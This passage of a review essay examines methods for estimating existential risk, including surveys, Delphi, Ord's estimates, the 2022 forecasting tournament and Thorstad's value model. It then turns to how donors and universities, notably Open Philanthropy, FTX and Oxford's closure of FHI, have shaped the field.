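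Risk estimates often rest on opinion. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on someone's judgement, including every source on AI. Surveys average many judgements in the hope that individual errors cancel out. This works only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful in a small field whose members attend the same conferences. The choice of average also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

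In the Delphi technique, experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons before they revise. How the interviewer asks also affects the answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. After he challenged them to say why it was impossible and to imagine what such a disease would be like, all but one accepted the possibility. Beard and colleagues count this as better information, though a sceptic could say that Manheim talked them into it.

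Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research teams, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Historical data and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
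| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar techniques | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

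The ratings are themselves informal judgements, but the low marks for philosophical arguments are easy to understand. The "doomsday argument" treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the first 5%, so probably less than 95% of all people are still to be born. Versions of this argument have produced conflicting estimates. One author derived less than a 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, and another derived a 20% chance that it dies out within a century.

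Beard and colleagues found no best method and recommended wider use of Delphi. They were more worried about carelessness, because researchers in the field often repeated poor estimates when better ones existed. Several authors cited an unpublished 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani that nobody can find online. Few people who offered personal estimates had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, although a few hours of practice is enough. Beard and colleagues blame concern for reputation, since an expert who admits doubt looks less credible than one who gives a precise number.

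In a reply published the same year, Seth Baum split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors, P = P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the chance of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the chance that its harm is severe enough to count as existential. Risk analysts have well-tested tools for estimating P₁, but P₂ depends on how well the survivors cope, and much less is known about that. If nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and a 1% chance of ending civilisation when it does, the risk is 0.1%, and a tenfold error in either number changes that result tenfold.

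Baum also observed that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The table supports this, as the only method with high marks for rigour, uncertainty and utility has the lowest mark for accessibility. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve both ease of use and quality. They have a point, since it takes little effort to write down one's reasoning and give a range for an estimate.

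### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best-known example of individual judgement. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of this risk comes from AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). He gave nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and all natural hazards together one in ten thousand. Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. They also assume that humanity will respond to the dangers, and without that response he would have said about one in three. Beard and colleagues instead assume in their review that efforts to reduce risk stay as they are. Two people can therefore give different estimates because they make different assumptions about the response, even if they agree about every danger.

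Cremer and Kemp object that it is unclear how anyone could assess the accuracy of Ord's one-in-six estimate, or whether his method justifies the scientific authority that lay readers give a number. No outcome could settle whether the estimate is accurate, because a century without an existential catastrophe is compatible with a risk of one in six and with a risk of one in a million. They add that his figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that may have little bearing on existential risk, and that journalists have repeatedly reported the total as the chance of extinction, although Ord's definition also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

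The usual defence is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion and declines to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve its risk. If it is weighing costs against benefits, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 50,000. Writing the number down at least lets others argue with it. This is a good reason to state estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate, and the government in the example needed to know only whether the risk was above or below 1 in 50,000. Baum similarly argues in his reply that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. A measure that is cheap and useful for other reasons, such as a larger food reserve, may be worth taking at any plausible level of risk.

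Cremer and Kemp also object that when the stakes are large enough, expected value justifies action at almost any probability above zero, so the quality of the estimate stops mattering. Bostrom's best-known calculation uses a figure of 10^16 future lives, but he has also used 10^52. Even if the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-20 would save 10^30 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Philosophers call a close relative of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger promises Pascal a quadrillion or more happy days in return for his wallet. Cremer and Kemp report that scholars usually reply that the dangers they work on, AI above all, are not improbable, but that reply again depends on the probability estimates. Cremer and Kemp suggest setting a minimum standard of plausibility,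 below which the field would ignore a danger however large the stakes.

### The 2022 tournament and what came after

Forecasting tournaments usually work because the questions resolve soon and the organisers can score the answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained that this suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, it brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

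Participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. For questions about dates after 2030, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

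| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

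The composition of the groups may also have kept their estimates apart. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than when they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the organisers had not tested this.

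All this weakens practical conclusions less than one might expect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as machines that capture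 carbon dioxide from the air. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the scoring did not serve its purpose of showing whose view of the long run deserved more trust. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but a person can foresee that AI will win mathematics medals and still doubt that it will kill anyone.

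Forecasters' short-run record in other exercises is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who found that superforecasters kept underestimating AI performance on benchmarks even after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%.

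A newer panel separates the forecast of AI progress from the forecast of harm. In a May and June 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a smaller and nearer danger, giving a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

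The field has also begun to use Delphi, as Beard and colleagues had urged. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reported three rounds with 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and the other six more than 5%. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 24 risks were independent, at least one such outcome would be about 89% likely by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with 62% by 2050 for a lower death toll. The risks overlap, and some, such as inequality, are not single events, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that experts give higher numbers when asked about dangers one at a time.

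### What lowering the risk is worth

Many people in the field treat a high estimate of existential risk, such as one in six, as a reason to put that risk first. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that in a simple model a high risk is not a reason to do so.

Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

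v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the expected value becomes v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r, a gain of f × v. The gain doesn't depend on r because a higher r means that the same proportional cut removes more danger now, but also that there is a shorter future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. With r = 1/6 and f = 0.1, the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of one century's value. Removing this century's risk completely would gain only v.

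The result changes if risk falls to a low level q after this century and stays there. The gain is then f × r × v/q. With q = 0.0001 per century, it comes to 0.1 × (1/6) × v/0.0001, or about 167v. The gain is this large mainly because q is so small. Survivors can expect about 1/q safe centuries, which here is ten thousand. If risk falls only to 1% per century, the gain is 1.7v. The gain also depends on how soon risk falls. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead of one, the gain drops from 167v to about 5v, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to reach safety.

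So a longtermist who believes risk is high now must also believe that it will soon become very low and stay low for thousands of years. Ord does believe this, and he calls the state with a low q "existential security". Others expect settlements on other planets or a well-designed superintelligence to provide it. Thorstad examined arguments from space settlement, growing wealth and growing wisdom and found none of them strong enough. For example, a Mars colony would survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but it might not escape a hostile AI.

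*Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a blog reply to a later paper by Thorstad, calls his objections thoughtful but disputes his corrections to the arithmetic. His critics can also reply that nobody has to be sure of a lasting fall in risk. A 10% chance of the optimistic case is worth almost 17v, which is still far more than 0.1v. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion then depends on a second probability that is even harder to check than Ord's.

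Another reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one. If value grows linearly, so that the second century is worth 2v and the third 3v, the gain in the constant-risk model rises from 0.1v to 0.6v, which is still small. There is also a case for reducing risk that doesn't depend on the distant future. If the chance of extinction this century were one in six, cutting it by a tenth would save about 130 million of the eight billion people alive today, in expectation. Thorstad's argument doesn't affect that case, but it does weaken the claim that the far future makes this work vastly more valuable than anything else.

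On his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad also complains that effective altruists rely too much on forum posts and unreviewed reports by members of their own movement for their estimates, and that influential estimates often come with little supporting argument. For example, in their review, Beard and colleagues take a superforecasting team's estimate of the risk of nuclear war from unpublished data, which they obtained through a post on an effective altruism website.

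### Climate change as a test case

People in the field disagree about the risk from climate change, which should be the easiest of the large risks to settle because thousands of scientists study it with the kind of model that Beard and colleagues rate highest. Ord put it at 1 in 1,000. John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, argued in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) that emissions are on course to cause less warming than people once feared and that farming would probably adapt. He struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000.

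Luke Kemp and ten co-authors, several of them prominent climate scientists, took the opposite view of the research in *Climate Endgame*, published the same summer. They argued that scientists had studied warming of 3°C or more too little given its likelihood. They proposed research on how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could combine to cause societies to collapse, but gave no probability of extinction.

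Part of this dispute is about evidence, and better measurements could in principle settle that part. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp's team that the literature already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so it is more likely to overstate catastrophic outcomes than to neglect them. Kemp's team answered that severe warming remains plausible even with moderate emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimates suggest.

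Another part is about which question to ask. Cremer and Kemp had already called "will this kill everyone?" the wrong one. Because hazards interact with each other and with weak points in society, they would ask how much climate change adds to the total risk. The two questions can have very different answers. If everything else poses a 16% risk of existential catastrophe, and climate change raises that by a twentieth by straining governments and provoking wars, it adds 0.8 percentage points. That is eight times Ord's figure for climate change and 800 times Halstead's ceiling for the direct risk.

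Ord and Halstead both consider such effects. Ord calls dangers that work this way "risk factors", although Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate them from direct risks. Halstead also estimated the indirect risk, chiefly through war between great powers, and his best guess was again about 1 in 100,000. He and Kemp therefore disagree even when both count indirect effects, because they differ on how much a hotter climate raises the risk of war and collapse. They also differ, as longtermists and third-wave authors often do, on how much a catastrophe matters if the survivors recover.

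Cremer and Kemp think the usual lists of hazards favour speculative ones. Climate scientists have data that rule out many stories about how warming could kill everyone. Nobody has such data about a superintelligent machine, so fewer stories about AI can be ruled out, and AI ranks higher. Ord calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", yet he considers it a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. He could reply that a lack of data is no reason to assume safety, and that a new kind of agent could be more dangerous than a hotter planet. But then the gap between his two figures reflects his judgement about AI more than any measurement.

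For climate change, the models supply much of Baum's P₁, the chance of a given amount of warming. They were not built to estimate P₂, the chance that civilisation fails to cope with it, so Halstead and Kemp rely on history, economics and judgement for that. Most of their disagreement about the total risk is about P₂.

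## Who pays for and houses the research, and what that changes

When evidence can't settle an estimate, the estimate depends a lot on who makes it, and therefore on who pays them. A small number of rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk, and critics conclude that these donors have shaped the field. Donors could do this by choosing the topics, choosing the researchers, making researchers afraid to publish criticism, or changing what researchers conclude. There is good evidence about the choice of topics, some about the choice of researchers, and almost none about changed conclusions. Whether researchers are afraid to publish criticism is disputed.

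### Where the money came from

Cremer and Kemp tallied the field's main funders on 1 December 2021. The largest was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up. It had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk. AI received 59% of this money, although some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. Elon Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, had backed its $25 million programme on AI safety.

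In December 2021, Open Philanthropy's public database listed no grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which relied on other donors. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded CSER and has continued to give to the field, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Templeton money, which came from outside effective altruism, supported some of CSER's third-wave work.

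Another large donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded longtermist projects in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. One of the fund's competitions offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's staff resigned. In an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead warned entrants that they would probably never receive the prizes and suggested saving their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

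FHI's accounts show how much one donor can change an institute. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists FHI's main sources of income.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
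| European Research Council | Mid-2010s | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was more than three times the total of the first three rows. FHI never spent a large part of it, which may be why Cremer and Kemp put Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at a little over $14 million. FHI had depended on a donor from the start, because the Martin School's money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who thought humanity faced a "make or break century".

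### Choosing topics and people

Academic and commercial funders steered FHI's topics at least as firmly as philanthropists did. The European Union paid for its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and FHI committed to studying the insurance industry's risk models in return for Amlin's money. Sandberg recalls that in the early years researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy's grants, by contrast, came with few restrictions, and staff used the freedom to set up their own research groups.

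Those grants can't explain why FHI turned to AI. FHI held its first conference on the subject in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom was working there when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Open Philanthropy's major grants came three and four years later. The researchers had influenced the donor first. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, came to take AI risk seriously. He credited Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. He also decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI.

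Karnofsky said openly that he had previously misjudged AI risk, which doesn't suggest that Open Philanthropy had been pursuing a hidden plan. His admission weakens the harshest version of the charge. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", with which its leaders and funders try to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. Crary (2026) makes a more limited claim, that effective altruism grew out of discussions about AGI and owed its fundraising success to its links with AI. The early contacts between Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky support Crary's account of the movement's origins.

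Even a donor that takes up researchers' ideas can change a field, by paying for much more work on those ideas than on others. Sometimes a donor also declines to fund certain kinds of work. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy says in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He adds that his team recommends such projects to other funders and has more trouble finding good ones than funding them. His example concerns advocacy, but a donor could limit research topics in the same way.

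Funders and institutes also influence a field by choosing whom to support. Suppose ten researchers apply for five posts at an institute. Five think AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the other five think the chance is 0.1%. If the institute hires only the first five, the average estimate rises from about 5% among the applicants to 10% among its researchers, without anyone changing their mind or hiding a result.

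FHI selected for a particular kind of person. It offered two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30% of them, partly so it could take chances on unusual people. It also funded doctoral students whose work closely matched its interests. Sandberg says the institute valued insight and honesty over credentials, and he doesn't describe screening people for their opinions. But people who already think a subject is important are more likely to apply, and to seem insightful to colleagues who agree with them.

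The university also limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and that the preference for postdocs from elite universities sometimes kept it from hiring members of under-represented groups. Critics who want the field to recruit more widely, such as Cremer and Kemp, therefore can't assume that a university will be more open than a donor.

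### The dispute over self-censorship

Cremer and Kemp wrote 28 versions of *Democratising Risk* and sent it to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. In a post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that several people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication and had said in private that researchers who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

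Funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry and offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism. A grant-maker called Nick promised such a paper would not count against its authors or their institutes in his decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy agreed and said whoever had given the warning did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

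Aaron Gertler, who had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to join Open Philanthropy, said that he had looked for a case of retaliation and never found one. He thought it inconceivable that FHI would lose its steady grants over one paper, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not cut off CSER's funding because it provided none. He conceded that he had seen important people answer good criticism with weak arguments.

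Cremer largely agreed with him about Open Philanthropy. She had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found nothing they told her convincing. Her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested that it would not punish critics. But some people who believed the warning had influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs, and they acted on that belief. She wanted to know how to prevent that even if the funder behaved well.

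If Cremer is right, Gertler's search couldn't have found the problem, because a funder has no reason to punish a paper that is never published. But her claim is hard to test, since critical papers would also be missing if few people had serious criticisms. *Democratising Risk* provides evidence for both sides. Cremer and Luke Kemp described pressure and lost friends and collaborators over the paper, but they published it under their own names while working at the field's two best-known institutes. An anonymous survey asking researchers what they had left unwritten, and why, would be more informative than either side's anecdotes.

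Cremer proposed breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, paying for critical work and giving more people a say in how the money is spent. Breaking up the funding bodies addresses the fear of offending a funder most directly, because a researcher with five possible funders can risk annoying one of them. A public promise from a funder is easy to make and depends on trust.

### Whether money changes conclusions

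No one in that dispute produced a case of a funder asking a researcher in the field to alter a result. The Future Fund's competition even offered large prizes for correcting the fund's own assumptions. But a funder can influence conclusions without making such a request, through how it judges the quality of research.

Rubi, the commenter who thought *Democratising Risk* covered too much, argued that nobody should lose funding for criticising the dominant view, though they might reasonably lose it for criticising it badly. Funders have to tell the two apart while holding the dominant view themselves. Another commenter thought it obvious that a Christian or animal-rights charity may choose applicants who share its commitments. Someone replied that a funder that keeps checking whether researchers accept its starting point may end up checking whether they accept its conclusions. A grant-maker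 who is sure that AI is the greatest danger will tend to find a paper with a different conclusion less well argued, and may sincerely believe that it is.

FHI received millions from Open Philanthropy and produced much of the longtermist literature, while CSER, which had no grants in Open Philanthropy's database, became the centre of systems research. Funding may have shaped this difference, but donors also tend to support institutes that already share their outlook. The comparison shows that funding and outlook go together, but it can't show which came first.

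### FHI and its university

Universities are supposed to protect researchers from dependence on funders, with secure posts and colleagues who judge their work by common standards. FHI wanted Oxford's name and some of its protection, but as few of its routines as possible. Its researchers did not have to teach, held few planning meetings and faced less and less pressure to publish in journals. The institute grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom to about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

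In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from raising money or hiring. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg calls this "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff measured paperwork in a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how much it had taken to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

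In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough also reports criticism of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI manager who later helped found CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his resignation letter but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg partly agrees, listing neglect of university politics among FHI's failures. Ough's evidence comes mostly from FHI's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and Oxford gave only a general statement about reviewing its research structures. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, which Open Philanthropy helps to fund.

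The two accounts are fairly consistent. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". As its outside funding grew, FHI needed the faculty's approval less, and it became larger than the faculty itself. At one point FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Open Philanthropy tried and failed, and staff said the attempt was poorly received.

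A scandal in 2023 added to the damage. Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that someone else was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that the email played no part. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, which supports that account. The faculty wasn't hostile to the whole subject either, since it also housed the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group working on big questions about the future, which outlived FHI.

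Much of the work continued elsewhere. FHI's largest team had left in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School and Sandberg to the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Others went to think-tanks, government and AI companies. But many of the people who hold FHI's ideas now work outside universities, where they depend more on donors or employers and no faculty judges their work.

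### Caution, creativity and private money

There is a good argument that a conventional university department would have been a poor home for FHI anyway. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that ordinary scientific incentives encourage caution, but studying existential risk needs creativity. A young researcher who needs publications does best with a question that reviewers recognise and a method they trust. No established method exists for studying a catastrophe that has never happened, so a field that rewarded only safe work would neglect many of its main questions.

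FHI's history supports Currie up to a point. In the early years its staff felt strong pressure to write what other academics would recognise as papers, and once it had unrestricted money it could start programmes on subjects such as the possible sentience of AI. It lost a good opportunity because of the university's rules. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, found a donor willing to pay for worldwide forecasts of later waves, but the expansion never happened because the university could not easily accept the grant, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers.

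Private donors can widen the range of research by paying for work that academic panels would reject. But they narrow it when most of the adventurous work depends on one donor's taste, because an idea that seems unpromising to both the panels and that donor goes unfunded. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than large sums. Such funding would protect creative researchers after a donor has chosen them, but the donor would still decide whom to fund.

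### What sociologists have found

The best-known study of the wider community is Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). It examines how people who worry about AI safety formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It argues that four of the community's activities reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow the debates online, take a job at an AI company and use safety research from the same forums there. Funding plays a part at several points, and Ahmed and colleagues say that the Future Fund's grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

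*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as an ethnography that found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to document their work and share it publicly so that outsiders can check it. This would help more with claims that outsiders can test, such as how a model behaves, than with a forecast for 2100.

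Ahmed and colleagues described one community, AI safety, in depth and did not study others for comparison. Physicists and economists also have jargon, prizes and teachers who steer students towards certain careers, so it isn't clear how unusual AI safety is. AI safety also overlaps only partly with existential risk studies.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, and finds that researchers connect mostly with others in their own field. This is firmer evidence of insularity than a description of forums, but ethics researchers keep to themselves as well, and a map of papers can't show whether donors caused the split. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about AI left behind academia's problems,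 and perhaps some of its strengths, when they built their own institutions.

Taillandier and colleagues come closest to studying the donors' influence directly. Their article draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and 15 later ones on AI safety. They found that effective altruists use their own rankings to challenge established experts and try to reshape whole fields. They also found much more doubt and disagreement than critics usually describe. One interviewee called expected values "magic numbers", and a researcher at Open Philanthropy said the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk in a way that perhaps seemed out of touch to other members. Interviews like these show how people explain their choices, but not what they would have studied with different funding.

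Wealthy funders have influenced other fields too. Taillandier and colleagues note that philanthropists have long trained political and economic elites and built up new areas of expertise. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If they are right, a field can have departments, journals and agreed methods and still be open to funders' influence.

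The collapse of FTX may offer a better test of funders' influence than interviews or maps of papers, because many researchers lost funding at once for reasons unrelated to the quality or conclusions of their work. If they later changed their topics or their estimates more than similar researchers who kept their grants, that would be evidence that funding had influenced their work.
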